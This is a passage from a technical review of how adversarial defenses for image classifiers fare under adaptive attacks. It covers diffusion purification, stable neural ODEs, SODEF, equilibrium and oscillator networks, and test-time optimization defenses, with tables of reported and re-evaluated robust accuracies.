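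The last error was the most damaging. MimicDiffusion, another purifier, builds its output from pure noise and uses the input image only as guidance, so an attacker gets no useful gradient without second derivatives. The MimicDiffusion paper reported 92.67% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Kassis and colleagues restored the missing gradients and measured 25.78%, even when the classifier took a majority vote over 128 purified copies.

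Their second criticism is that most evaluations purify the final attacked image only once before checking the answer. An image that fools the classifier in 20% of runs will usually count as correctly classified, but an attacker who can submit it ten times has an 89% chance of at least one success. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) had already raised this problem in *DiffHammer*. They also argued that averaging gradients over all random runs weakens an attack, and proposed concentrating on the vulnerable runs.

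Kassis and colleagues therefore used two other measures. Worst-case accuracy counts an image as correct only if all ten purified copies get the right label. Majority-vote accuracy uses the most common label among the ten. Under AutoAttack with corrected gradients, DiffPure kept 17.19% worst-case accuracy and 39.45% majority-vote accuracy on 256 CIFAR-10 images.

The worst-case figure partly measures luck. The attack checks ten copies at each of up to 100 steps and stops at the first error, so it has up to 1,000 chances to find one. An image with a 0.2% chance of error per copy would fail 86% of the time. Such repeated attempts are a real threat to a spam filter, because a sender can keep resubmitting, but the majority vote is a better measure of whether a perturbation reliably changes the answer.

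With the gradients corrected, the specialized attacks gained little in the majority-vote tests. *DiffAttack*'s extra loss left DiffPure with the same 39.45% accuracy as the standard attack, and the method of Wang and colleagues lowered it to 38.28%, a difference of three images. On ImageNet with a transformer classifier, *DiffAttack*'s loss was weaker than the standard attack, leaving accuracy 9.4 points higher.

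The next table collects the main re-evaluations. All limits are ℓ∞, and the two CIFAR-10 rows marked with an asterisk use a larger classifier.

| Defense | Dataset and limit | New attack | Earlier figure | Re-evaluated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | PGD with EoT, shortened process (Lee and Kim) | 70.64% | 46.84% |
| DiffPure | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Extra loss at intermediate steps (*DiffAttack*) | 70.64% | 46.88% |
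| DiffPure | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | PGD with EoT, exact gradients (*ADBM*) | 70.64% | 45.83% |
| DiffPure* | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | AutoAttack, corrected gradients, majority vote (Kassis and colleagues) | 71.29% | 39.45% |
| DiffPure, ResNet-50 | ImageNet, 4/255 | Extra loss at intermediate steps (*DiffAttack*) | 40.93% | 28.13% |
| DiffPure, WideResNet-50-2 | ImageNet, 4/255 | AutoAttack, corrected gradients, majority vote (Kassis and colleagues) | 44.39% | 29.69% |
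| GDMP | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | PGD with EoT, shortened process (Lee and Kim) | 75.59% | 24.06% |
| GDMP* | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | AutoAttack, corrected gradients, majority vote (Kassis and colleagues) | – | 16.8% |
| MimicDiffusion | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | AutoAttack, corrected gradients, majority vote (Kassis and colleagues) | 92.67% | 25.78% |

### Randomness or denoising?

DiffPure could resist an attack because it removes the perturbation, or because the attacker can't predict the noise. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* separates the two by revealing the random draws to the attacker. For a DiffPure-style purifier on CIFAR-10, PGD with EoT gave these results:

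| What the attacker knows besides the model | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 47.27% |
| The noise added at the start | 45.41% |
| The noise added during the reverse process | 35.25% |
| All the noise | 16.80% |

Knowing the initial noise barely helped attackers, because the reverse process keeps adding more. When the reverse process was deterministic, knowing the initial noise let them remove almost all the robustness. These results fit poorly with the original explanation that the initial noise washes the perturbation out.

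When *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* used the same random seed for the attack and the test, accuracy fell from 71.9% to 23.7% on CIFAR-10 and from 63.7% to 29.5% on ImageNet. These drops overstate the effect of knowing the seed, because the higher figures come from attacks that did not average over random runs (EoT). On CIFAR-10, averaging alone reduced accuracy from 71.9% to 59.3%.

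In the same experiments, purification moved attacked CIFAR-10 images further from the clean originals, increasing the average ℓ2 distance from 1.08 to 3.64. Most of this movement depends on the random draw. Different draws moved the same image in only weakly related directions, with an average correlation of 0.22, while the same draw moved slightly different versions of that image in almost the same direction, with a correlation of 0.93.

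With the noise fixed, the purifier pulls neighbouring images together around a new point. At 100 noise levels, it shrank small random changes to about 23% of their size, and this compression predicted robust accuracy well. As the compression became stronger, accuracy with fixed noise rose from 8.6% at 50 levels to 23.7% at 100 and 35.3% at 150. But the purifier mostly preserved changes along the manifold of natural images, and the manifold argument does not cover those changes.

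Whether the protection from randomness counts as robustness depends on the threat model. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* treats it as gradient masking. It describes EoT as a transfer attack, since the perturbation is computed on the average of many random draws and then tested on a single draw. The correlation between an EoT perturbation and the best perturbation for a particular draw was only 0.17. However, under the usual white-box assumption, the attacker knows the model but not the draws, and so can't compute that best perturbation before the defense runs.

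*Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* defends randomness on these grounds. In its experiment, the purifier was limited to 128 known sets of noise, and the attack targeted the average over all of them. The loss rose much less than in an attack on a single known set, so the noise protected the classifier even though the attacker knew every possible set. This was a one-step attack on 128 images, and a longer one might find a perturbation that works for more of the sets. The result is still a reasonable objection to treating the fixed-noise figure as the defense's true accuracy. That figure measures only the denoising, while the accuracy under EoT also includes the benefit of secret noise when the attacker has few tries.

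### Purifiers that train on attacked images

Ordinary diffusion models are not trained on adversarial perturbations. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* fine-tuned one to remove them. The paper computed perturbations that made a classifier err on the denoised image, then replaced their values with Gaussian ones in the same rank order, so the largest Gaussian value went where the largest original value had been. The model learned to remove this mixture of random and adversarial noise.

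Fine-tuning raised DiffPure's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 55.96% to 62.11% under PGD with 20 steps and ten random runs per step. Under a stronger attack with 200 steps and 20 runs, it raised accuracy from 48.93% to 55.76%. Fine-tuned purifiers also did better when the attacker knew all the noise, so the denoising itself had improved. On ImageNet, accuracy rose only from 35.31% to 35.83%. *ADBM* also trains its purifier on attacked images.

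Kassis and colleagues say that accurate gradients lowered DiffPure's accuracy from 62.11% to 48.05% in a test with one purification, but 62.11% is the published figure for the fine-tuned version, which seems to have been confused with the standard one. The drop from the standard version's 55.96% is much smaller, and other groups had already measured about 46%. Kassis and colleagues have stronger evidence from comparing attacks under the same protocol, where a full-gradient attack left 36.91% worst-case accuracy with the earlier code and 17.19% with theirs.

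### How defenders have replied

Designers of newer purifiers mostly accept that the early scores were too high. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) acknowledges that AutoAttack overestimates the robustness of diffusion defenses and that PGD with EoT is more effective, but still uses AutoAttack with full gradients to allow comparison with adversarial training. The choice of attack can change the result of that comparison. In *Adversarial Guided Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2024), adversarially trained models did better than purifiers under PGD with EoT but worse under AutoAttack. Reporting the lower score for each model would keep the choice of attack from favoring either side.

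Another reply is that these attacks require a lot of computation. Attacking 1,024 ImageNet pictures with 200 steps and 20 random runs per step took about seven days on eight graphics cards, and *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* argues that attacks on larger images require much more computation. This may deter some attackers, but an attacker has to find a perturbation only once. The defense also takes substantial computation, and Nie and colleagues concede that DiffPure is too slow for real-time use.

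Kassis and colleagues also designed an attack that changes neighbouring pixels together, which makes the changes harder for a denoiser to remove. It limits how different the image looks, using a perceptual measure, instead of limiting the size of each pixel change. DiffPure's majority-vote accuracy fell to about 3% on CIFAR-10 and 0% on ImageNet. *TARO* (2026) confirms the drop, measuring 0.0% accuracy for a related purifier on CIFAR-10, but reports that its own purifier, which optimizes each image, remains substantially more robust. One of its checks was only a transfer attack, because it reused perturbations computed on the other purifier. A direct attack has to differentiate through the optimization, and MimicDiffusion shows how much omitting a second derivative can inflate a robustness score.

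### Compared with a good static model

On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, DiffPure keeps about 46% accuracy when it purifies each image once. Lee and Kim measured 66.01% under PGD and 63.38% under AutoAttack for an adversarially trained network of the same design, and the best static model on RobustBench reaches 75.28%. Lee and Kim's own purifier, which repeats the process eight times with gradually more noise, reached 55.82%. Adding purification in front of an adversarially trained network reduced its accuracy from 69.03% to 58.24%.

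The gap on ImageNet is smaller. Under PGD with EoT at 4/255, DiffPure scored 38.71%, Lee and Kim's purifier 42.15%, and the best adversarially trained network in Lee and Kim's comparison 39.11%. But Lee and Kim attacked the purifiers for only 20 steps. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* reports that an ImageNet purifier's accuracy fell from 46.92% to 35.31% when the attack used 200 steps instead of 20 and twice as many random runs. A similar drop would put Lee and Kim's purifier below the adversarially trained network.

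The evidence for purifiers is stronger on attacks that a static model has not trained on. Nie and colleagues reported 55.0% accuracy for DiffPure under StAdv, which shifts pixels, compared with 4.8% for a network adversarially trained on ℓ∞ perturbations. But they used adjoint gradients, so the DiffPure result needs the same re-evaluation as the ℓ∞ scores.

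## Do networks that settle into a stable state resist attack?

Another family of defenses repeatedly updates the network's activity, rather than cleaning the image, until that activity settles or nearly does. The designers hope that the effect of an attacker's small perturbation will fade during these updates.

### The argument from stability

A marble at the bottom of a bowl rolls back after a small push. If a network's state behaves like the marble, two nearly identical images should lead to the same final state and get the same label.

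This argument treats the perturbation as a one-time displacement of the state. In many of these networks, the image is an input to every round, so the perturbation acts for as long as the network runs. For example, the one-pixel loop from the discussion of gradients, s ← 0.8s + 0.1x, settles at s = x/2. If something displaces s once, each round removes a fifth of the remaining displacement, and about 1% is left after 20 rounds. But if an attacker raises the pixel x by 0.1, the resting state itself rises by 0.05, and more rounds only bring s closer to the shifted value. Stability doesn't limit the size of this shift. With 0.99 in place of 0.8, the loop is still stable but settles at 10x, so the resting state shifts by ten times any change to the pixel.

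A small change in the input can do more damage when a network has several resting states. Suppose a state s changes at the rate ds/dt = s − s³ + x, where x is the input, a positive s means "cat" and a negative s means "truck". At x = 0, the stable resting states are 1 and −1. At x = −0.3, the "cat" state moves to 0.79 but remains stable. At x = −0.4, it no longer exists, and s falls to −1.16. An attacker who lowers x from −0.3 to −0.4 therefore changes the answer permanently. Stopping the network early could preserve the right answer, because s takes time to fall.

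Some networks use the image only to set the starting state, and in these networks the effect of a perturbation to the image can fade. But if such a network had a single resting state, it would eventually give every image the same answer. If it has several, it shares a weakness with the attractor network of Tang and colleagues: a perturbation that moves the starting state across the boundary between two resting states grows. For example, in the same equation with x fixed at 0, starting points of 0.1 and −0.1 lead to resting states of 1 and −1.

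Settling also makes the boundary hard to find for an attacker who relies on gradients. Almost every positive starting point ends near 1, so for a starting point of 0.1, the derivative of s at time 10 with respect to the starting point is only about 0.000002, even though the boundary is just 0.1 away.

### A provably stable network that failed

A neural ODE (ordinary differential equation) replaces a stack of layers with a rule for how fast the state changes, dz/dt = f(z). Earlier layers supply the starting state z(0), a numerical solver computes the state up to a chosen integration time T, and the last layer classifies z(T).

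Huang, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness of Stabilized NeuralODEs Might be from Obfuscated Gradients*, designed a neural ODE that is provably Lyapunov stable, meaning that states that start close enough together stay close at all later times. Two groups of units drive each other, with weights W in one direction and −Wᵀ in the other. Without the nonlinearity, the joint state would only rotate, so a perturbation would keep its size. The theorem guarantees a safe radius around each starting state, but that radius could be much smaller than the perturbation an attacker is allowed. The theorem also assumes a little damping, which the researchers set to zero by default in their experiments.

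A ten-layer ResNet with one such block in place of its first layer, trained on clean CIFAR-10 images, classified 91.57% of clean images correctly and kept 62.35% accuracy under 20 steps of PGD at about 8/255. The same ResNet without the block reached 45.24% after adversarial training with TRADES, which penalizes changes in the network's output between clean and attacked images. But the stable network's accuracy fell to 11.68% under the gradient-free SPSA attack and to 0% under the Carlini–Wagner (CW) attack, which uses the margin between scores instead of the cross-entropy.

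Huang and colleagues traced the high PGD score to the solver. An adaptive solver compares two estimates of each step and adjusts the step size according to how much they differ, so a small change in the image can also change the steps. The researchers concluded that these changes disturb the gradients. In a larger network with the stable block, accuracy under PGD was 71.20% with one adaptive solver but 0% with either of two fixed-step solvers. Ordinary neural ODEs without the stability guarantee showed the same pattern, at 42.69% and 0%, so the guarantee can't explain the apparent robustness.

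### SODEF

Kang, Ding and colleagues (2021), in *Stable Neural ODE with Lyapunov-Stable Equilibrium Points for Defending Against Adversarial Attacks*, wanted perturbations to shrink, not just to stop growing. Their defense, SODEF, trains a neural ODE so that the features of each image start near a stable equilibrium, a point where f is zero and nearby states converge. The training loss encourages three properties:

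- f(z(0)) is small, so the features start almost at rest.
- The diagonal entries of the Jacobian of f are negative, so each feature pulls itself back.
- Each diagonal entry outweighs the rest of its row, so the other features can't cancel that pull.

SODEF's training encourages the Jacobian to have negative diagonal entries and to be strictly diagonally dominant. If both conditions hold exactly at an equilibrium, every eigenvalue of the Jacobian has a negative real part, and small displacements die out. SODEF also fixes the last layer's weights so that the directions for different classes are as far apart as possible.

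Kang and colleagues proved that the features can't all be stable equilibria if they fill a continuous region. If f is zero throughout the region, it is also flat there, so nothing pulls a displaced state back. They therefore required only that features be near equilibria on average. These conditions set no minimum strength for the pull. For example, f(z) = −0.01(z − z*) pulls every state toward z*, but after an integration time of 5, a displacement still has 95% of its original size. The proof that the conditions can be met uses functions of this form, with the pull made as weak as necessary. The training loss does reward a stronger pull, but it gives no guaranteed radius. The feature extractor may also make a perturbation much larger before it reaches the ODE.

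The experiments seemed to support the argument. The next table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ2 limit of 0.5, for networks trained without attacked images. The third column gives accuracy against AutoAttack's version of PGD with the cross-entropy loss.

| Integration time | No attack | PGD version | Square Attack | Full AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.10% | 3.52% | 73.95% | 0.10% |
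| 5 | 95.05% | 8.59% | 80.30% | 3.34% |
| 6 | 95.00% | 12.59% | 80.62% | 4.52% |
| 7 | 94.92% | 73.05% | 81.30% | 24.22% |
| 8 | 95.10% | 92.41% | 80.86% | 80.16% |
| 10 | 95.02% | 92.67% | 85.55% | 82.81% |

Kang and colleagues present the rise in accuracy with integration time as an expected result of stability. But between times 6 and 8, accuracy rose by 80 points under the gradient attack and hardly changed under the gradient-free Square Attack. A network that had become much more robust should have resisted both attacks better. At times 8 and 10, Square Attack was also stronger than every gradient attack tested, which is a standard sign of gradient masking. From time 5 onward, accuracy under FAB was exactly the same as clean accuracy, so FAB apparently found no perturbation that caused an error.

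A transfer attack also suggests gradient masking. In another CIFAR-10 test, SODEF kept 55.59% accuracy under direct PGD but only 34% against perturbations computed on an ordinary ResNet-18. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that masking may be responsible. They later repeated the test with a simpler SODEF whose ODE was linear. This time the direct attack was stronger, leaving 29.2% accuracy, compared with 43.9% and 51.3% under two transfer attacks. This is reassuring about the linear version, but it may not hold for the original, because a linear equation is much easier to differentiate.

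The adaptive solver probably doesn't fully explain SODEF's scores, because accuracy under a one-step attack was between 68% and 71% with both adaptive and fixed steps. The shrinking derivatives of a settling system are another possible cause.

### A transfer test that used mostly clean images

SODEF can also be combined with an adversarially trained network. Kang and colleagues froze a TRADES network, replaced its last layer with SODEF, and reported that accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 53.69% to 57.76% with an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, and from 59.42% to 67.75% with an ℓ2 limit of 0.5. The ℓ∞ results for the individual attacks already looked suspicious, because Square Attack was the weakest of the four against the TRADES network but the strongest against the combination.

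Their evaluation also included a transfer attack, which ran AutoAttack on the static TRADES network and gave the resulting images to SODEF. Croce and colleagues found an error in this test. By default, AutoAttack returns the original image if the network already misclassifies it or if no attack succeeds. The TRADES network misclassifies about 15% of clean images and withstands AutoAttack on another 54%, so more than two thirds of the "attacked" images were unaltered, and SODEF's correct classifications of these clean images were counted as robustness.

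The altered images were also weaker attacks than they could have been. Once AutoAttack finds a wrong answer, it doesn't go on to increase the network's confidence in it, so an image may lie only just past the static network's decision boundary. SODEF's boundary is slightly different, so it classifies some of these images correctly.

Croce and colleagues instead ran AutoAttack's version of PGD for 100 steps on every image, whether or not it had already changed the static network's answer. They used three loss functions and counted the attack as successful if any of the resulting images fooled SODEF. These are the results for 1,000 images:

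| Limit | Static network, AutoAttack | SODEF, AutoAttack images | SODEF, full-length PGD images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞, 8/255 | 53.9% | 60.9% | 52.2% |
| ℓ2, 0.5 | 59.1% | 66.8% | 58.2% |

SODEF was thus slightly less accurate under attack than the network it was meant to protect. The 1.7-point difference under the ℓ∞ limit is only 17 images, but the 52.2% comes from an attack that did not use SODEF's gradients, and a direct attack might lower it further. Croce and colleagues did not test the versions trained without attacked images, so the figures of around 80% in the earlier table come only from the original evaluation.

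### Equilibrium networks

The fixed point of an equilibrium network, z* = f(z*; x), changes with the image x, just as the resting state does in the one-pixel loop. Yang and colleagues similarly note that the error in each state comes from both the previous state's error and the perturbed image.

They therefore tried classifying from an earlier state, when the second source had acted fewer times. This seemed to work very well. One adversarially trained network, run for up to 50 rounds, had 73.51% clean accuracy and 36.70% accuracy under PGD when they used its final state. Using an early state raised clean accuracy to 86.98% and accuracy under the same attack to 73.93%.

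But the attack had used the gradient of the final state, while the defended network took its answer from an early state. To target the early state, Yang and colleagues needed gradients from partway through the computation. One method runs a few ordinary rounds from an intermediate state and backpropagates through them. The other updates an estimate of the gradient alongside the state, reusing the solver's approximation of the inverse Jacobian. The defended network's accuracy was 75.25% when the attack used the final-state gradient, but 12.44% when it used an intermediate gradient from the second method. The early state was much less robust than the final state, perhaps because adversarial training had targeted only the final one.

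The best defense was to average all the states. The next table compares equilibrium networks using this defense with ordinary residual networks of the same size, all adversarially trained on CIFAR-10 and attacked at 8/255. Each equilibrium figure is the lowest under any of the gradients Yang and colleagues tried.

| Network | Weights | No attack | PGD, ten steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
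| ResNet-18 | 10 million | 82.52% | 53.58% | 48.51% |
| Equilibrium network | 10 million | 79.67% | 47.12% | 48.37% |
| WideResNet-34-10 | 48 million | 86.07% | 56.60% | 52.19% |
| Larger equilibrium network | 48 million | 81.17% | 51.70% | 54.09% |

The equilibrium networks were not clearly more robust than static networks with the same training, and their clean accuracy was three to five points lower. Under whichever attack lowered each network's accuracy more, AutoAttack or plain PGD, the smaller equilibrium network scored 47.12% against 48.51% for its static counterpart, and the larger scored 51.70% against 52.19%. Yang and colleagues call the equilibrium networks competitive with, or slightly better than, ordinary ones, and the larger one leads by two points under AutoAttack. But AutoAttack was weaker than PGD against both equilibrium networks, which suggests that it adapted poorly to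 their gradients.

Ordinary equilibrium networks are not naturally resistant to perturbations. Without adversarial training, Yang and colleagues' network had 92.53% clean accuracy and 0% under ten-step PGD. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* describes equilibrium networks as naturally resistant, but it cites a 2024 design with Lyapunov-stable fixed points. Some other variants restrict the layer so that it always has exactly one fixed point, which makes provable bounds possible.

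### Do more iterations help at test time?

Yang and colleagues also measured the accuracy of that ordinarily trained network after each of its first eight rounds. Accuracy on clean images rose from 38.81% after one round to 82.62% after two and 92.53% after eight. Accuracy under PGD at 8/255 was 2.00% after one round and 0.00% after every later one, so the extra rounds gave no protection. The experiment covers only one network, and a network trained to resist attacks might behave differently.

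Extra rounds can also help with hard puzzles. In *Artificial Kuramoto Oscillatory Neurons*, Miyato, Löwe and colleagues (2024) trained a recurrent network to solve Sudoku puzzles in 16 steps, then ran it for longer. On puzzles with fewer given digits than most of those in training, the share it solved rose from 17% to 52%. A second network, which repeated an ordinary attention layer, improved from 14% to 34% on the hard puzzles but dropped from 99.3% to 95.7% on familiar ones. Like noisy or half-hidden objects, these puzzles were not chosen to exploit the network's own errors, so the gains are weak evidence of robustness to adversarial images.

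### Networks of oscillators

The Sudoku solver belongs to a family called AKOrN, after the paper's title. It adapts the Kuramoto model, which physicists use to describe how oscillators such as flashing fireflies fall into step. In AKOrN each unit is an arrow of length 1 with N coordinates. With N = 2 it is a point on a circle, and its angle carries the information. At every step, arrow x_i changes as follows:

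Δx_i = Ω_i x_i + Proj(c_i + Σ_j J_ij x_j)

x_i ← (x_i + γ Δx_i) / ‖x_i + γ Δx_i‖

Ω_i makes the arrow rotate on its own. The drive c_i comes from the image or the previous block and stays constant across steps. The weights J_ij turn the arrow toward or away from its neighbours. Proj removes the part of the pull that would only lengthen the arrow. γ is the step size, and the division restores the length to 1. After the last step, a readout computes the lengths of weighted sums of arrows. These lengths don't change if all the arrows turn by the same angle, so the readout depends only on the arrows' relative directions.

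The neighbours can weaken a perturbation's effect. Suppose one arrow has a drive of strength 1 and its neighbours pull with a combined strength of 3, all at an angle of 0°. If an attacker turns the drive to 40° and the neighbours stay at 0°, the arrow settles at about 10°. This shift never fades, because the drive stays at 40° while the network runs. An attacker can also turn the drives of a whole region together. The neighbours then turn too, and the region's angle relative to the rest of the image changes by much more.

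With symmetric connections and a few other restrictions, every update of the underlying equation lowers an energy, so the arrows tend to settle. Miyato and colleagues dropped the symmetry because their networks performed better without it, although the energy still fell fairly steadily in practice. The stability argument therefore helps motivate AKOrN but doesn't guarantee that the network will settle.

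Miyato and colleagues describe their network, AKOrN, as robust by design. They trained AKOrN classifiers on clean CIFAR-10 images and attacked them with AutoAttack at 8/255, averaging gradients over random runs because the network's neurons, which are unit vectors, can start in random directions. A convolutional version had 88.91% accuracy on clean images and 58.91% under attack, while a version with an attention block had 91.23% and 51.56%. An ordinary ResNet-18 with the same kind of training had 94.41% and 0%.

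### Oscillatory Predictive Learning

*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* adds predictive pretraining to AKOrN, a combination called Oscillatory Predictive Learning (OPL). The network first trains without labels for 400 epochs, learning to predict its representation of one altered version of an image from another. It then trains on labelled images for 400 more epochs. The standard network has three blocks with three steps each, and its arrows have two coordinates.

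OPL averaged 76.63% accuracy under the randomized version of AutoAttack across five training runs, with a standard deviation of 0.76 points. On the harder CIFAR-100, it reached 50.44%. An ordinary ResNet-50 given the same pretraining stayed below 1%. OPL required an estimated 358 times less computation to train than a leading adversarially trained model.

The researchers ran several checks for gradient masking. Increasing the number of PGD steps from ten to 100 lowered accuracy from 79.80% to 76.10%, which they take as a sign that the gradients are useful. Accuracy under Square Attack was 81.81%, so it was weaker than the white-box attacks, as expected if gradients aren't masked. Random starting directions don't seem to be the main source of the score, since a model with fixed starting directions reached 76.81%. It would be worth testing that model with the full AutoAttack, because the randomized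 version of AutoAttack leaves out FAB and Square Attack.

The results differed under a transfer attack, in which the researchers computed perturbations with 100 PGD steps on an ordinary ResNet-50 and tried them on both oscillator networks.

| Attack at 8/255 | AKOrN alone | OPL |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.99% | 86.81% |
| AutoAttack, randomized version | 64.98% | 76.63% |
| Transfer from ResNet-50 | 67.05% | 70.59% |

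OPL's accuracy was 76.63% under AutoAttack, which uses full access to the network, but only 70.59% under a transfer attack that uses no information about the network. The AutoAttack figure therefore overstates OPL's worst-case accuracy, and the researchers warn that stronger adaptive attacks may lower it further. Counting only images that survive both attacks could bring accuracy below 70.59%. The benefit of pretraining also shrinks, from 11.7 points under AutoAttack to 3.5 under transfer. For AKOrN alone, AutoAttack was slightly stronger than the transfer attack, so the warning sign of a stronger transfer attack appears only after pretraining.

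OPL lost 16 points to perturbations from an ordinary network. The adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues lost just over one point in a similar test at the same perturbation limit, though with a different source network. OPL therefore seems to share many more of an ordinary network's weaknesses than their network does. OPL's headline accuracy is slightly above the 75.28% of the best static model on RobustBench, but its accuracy against the transferred perturbations is below that figure.

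The robustness also depends heavily on the settings. The researchers trained a separate network for each row of the next table.

| Coordinates per arrow | Steps per block | No attack | AutoAttack, randomized version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 86.81% | 76.63% |
| 2 | 5 | 65.36% | 54.05% |
| 4 | 3 | 92.06% | 0.03% |
| 4 | 5 | 92.10% | 0.02% |

With two coordinates, going from three steps to five cut robust accuracy by about 23 points and clean accuracy by 21, so most of the lost robustness seems to come from the network learning the task less well. The result counts against the idea that more settling brings more robustness, though it doesn't show what happens when one trained network runs for longer. Three steps per block are also very few for an argument that relies on activity converging.

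Increasing the number of coordinates from two to four improved clean accuracy but removed practically all the robustness. The researchers conjecture that arrows confined to a circle have to align with their neighbours, while two more dimensions leave room for perturbations that this alignment doesn't suppress. They have no theory that predicts which settings will be robust.

The other possibility is that two-coordinate networks have similar weaknesses but give attackers worse gradients. SODEF's score also jumped when one setting changed, and so did the score of the stable ODE network when the solver changed. One could test this by computing perturbations on a four-coordinate OPL network, where gradient attacks clearly work, and transferring them to the two-coordinate version. The two designs are much more alike than OPL and a ResNet-50, so the attack should transfer better if they share weaknesses.

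In an additional set of experiments, two runs with identical listed settings reached 75.85% and 30.13% accuracy under attack. The less robust run had higher clean accuracy, at 89.61% compared with 87.91%.

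## What happened when defenses that optimize at test time were attacked adaptively?

In 2022, Croce and colleagues re-evaluated nine defenses, including SODEF, which turned out to be slightly less accurate under attack than its underlying network. Most of the nine solve a small optimization problem for each test image to find a change to the image, or to the network's internal activity, that should undo an attack. They then classify the result.

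The table gives the results on CIFAR-10. The perturbation limit is 8/255, except for closed-loop control, where it is 2/255. The static network is the same classifier without its test-time step, and running times are relative to it.

| Defense | What it changes | Running time | Reported accuracy | Re-evaluated accuracy | Static network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SODEF | Activity | 2× | 57.76% | 52.2% | 53.9% |
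| Closed-loop control | Activity | 59× | 34.5% | 5.6% | 0.0% |
| HD | Image | 46× | 65.70% | 61.0% | 63.0% |
| Anti-adversaries | Image | 8× | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% |
| Self-supervised purification | Image | 518× | 51.02% | 3.7% | 0.0% |
| ATLD | Image | 4× | 65.07% | 12.6% | 7.7% |
| AID-Purifier | Image | 40× | 52.65% | 43.8% | 49.3% |
| Contrastive reversal | Image | 407× | 63.83% | 58.4% | 59.4% |
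| ADP | Image | 176× | 69.71% | 33.7% | 0.0% |

The 34.5% for closed-loop control is what Croce and colleagues measured when they rebuilt the defense. Its designers had reported 50%.

Five of the defenses use a static network that is already robust: SODEF, HD, anti-adversaries, AID-Purifier and contrastive reversal. Four of them scored 1 to 5.5 points lower than the static network alone, and anti-adversaries scored the same. One point is only ten images in a sample of 1,000, so it is safer to conclude that the test-time step adds nothing than that it always does harm. The other four defenses protect networks with little or no robustness of their own. They improved robustness, but even ADP, the best of them, scored far below a good static model.

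Six of the nine reported figures came mainly from transfer attacks computed on static networks, which ignore the very step that the designers added.

HD (Wu, Pan and colleagues, 2021) changes the image to raise the cross-entropy summed over all classes, on the theory that wrong predictions are easier to change than correct ones. Perturbations computed on a shortened version of HD removed its apparent gain. ATLD (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) takes one step toward images that a second network rates as clean. It failed largely because its static network's accuracy fell from 65.40% under a weaker attack to 7.7% under a stronger one. AID-Purifier (Hwang, Lee and Rhee, 2021) changes the image until a detector rates it as unlikely to be an attack. Its accuracy was 56.0% under transferred perturbations and 43.8% under a direct attack.

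AID-Purifier is also a partial exception to the overall result. On photographs of house numbers, with a perturbation limit of 12/255, it raised accuracy under the longest attack from 10.5% to 25.0%. But the static network was unusually weak on these images, since ordinary adversarial training can achieve more than 40% accuracy.

### Correcting the network's activity

Chen, Li and Zhang (2021) designed closed-loop control on the assumption that a perturbation corrupts the network's activity more with each layer. The defense adds a correction, called a control, to each layer's output. Principal component analysis or a small autoencoder first fits a low-dimensional surface to each layer's normal activity. For each test image, gradient descent then adjusts all the controls together to bring every layer's activity closer to its surface. A final forward pass with these controls classifies the image.

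The designers tested the defense with perturbations computed on the unprotected network. They argued that an adaptive attack was infeasible because the attacker would have to steer the controls toward zero, and because the gradient through the optimization was too hard to calculate. Croce and colleagues reject both arguments because the defense can give a wrong answer with nonzero controls, and an attacker can use an approximate gradient.

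Their attack let the optimization finish, treated the controls as constants, and backpropagated through the last forward pass only. Suppose a unit's activity is 5, the nearest point on the surface is 3, and the control removes three quarters of the difference, which brings the unit to 3.5. If the attacker raises the activity from 5 to 5.1, the control also changes, and the corrected value rises only to 3.525. An attacker who treats the control as constant expects 3.6. This estimates the effect as four times too large, but PGD needs only the sign, which is correct.

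The approximation was good enough for twenty steps of PGD to reduce accuracy from 34.5% to 9.5%, and AutoAttack's version of PGD reduced it to 5.6%. Croce and colleagues had to train their own network and search for settings that the designers had not documented, so their copy may be somewhat weaker than the original. But the designers had reported only 11% accuracy at the usual limit of 8/255, which already suggested that the defense was not competitive.

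### Agreement between two versions of an image

Shi, Holtz and Mishne (2020) purify images with a self-supervised loss, meaning one that needs no label. Their best version for CIFAR-10 alters the image in two ways, a₁ and a₂, and measures how much the classifier's outputs differ:

‖f(a₁(x)) − f(a₂(x))‖.

Training lowers this loss along with the usual classification loss. At test time, five PGD steps change the image to lower the loss again. The defense repeats the search with eleven size limits and keeps the image with the lowest loss. This takes 110 forward and backward passes before the final classification, so the defense had the longest running time in the study.

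The reported 51.02% comes from a one-step attack on the static network. Croce and colleagues got the 3.7% by attacking the full defense for 1,000 steps, with gradients averaged over the purifier's intermediate images.

The defense may be so weak because its loss rewards agreement between the classifier's predictions without using the correct class. If the classifier confidently labels both versions of a cat picture "truck", the loss is low and gives the purifier little signal to change the image. An attacker therefore has to find images on which the classifier is consistently wrong.

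### Raising the classifier's confidence

An attack usually lowers a classifier's confidence in the right class. Alfarra, Pérez and colleagues (2022) tried to cancel this effect by adding an "anti-adversary" perturbation to each image. Their defense uses the static network's first prediction as the label and takes two gradient steps on the image to lower the cross-entropy for that label.

But the network makes its first prediction on the attacked image, and if that prediction is wrong, the two steps only make the network more confident in it. Croce and colleagues point out that the defense therefore inherits the static network's decision boundary. They saw occasional exceptions, which they attribute to numerical errors. The exceptions disappeared with a smaller step size.

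The defense works like the earlier example, in which a margin doubles until the gradient rounds to zero. This explains why accuracy under the label-based RayS attack was 66.6% both with and without the defense.

The designers had also tried label-based attacks, but these probably failed, because both versions kept 86.0% accuracy, close to the 88.0% on clean images. They knew that perturbations computed on the static network would get past the defense, yet they left transfer attacks out of the tests that produced the 79.2% figure. When Croce and colleagues ran a transfer attack, it reduced both versions to 63.7%, so even the 66.6% in the table is too high. This result is the most direct evidence that the defense does nothing, although closed-loop control had looked strong under a transfer attack.

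### Comparing an image with other images

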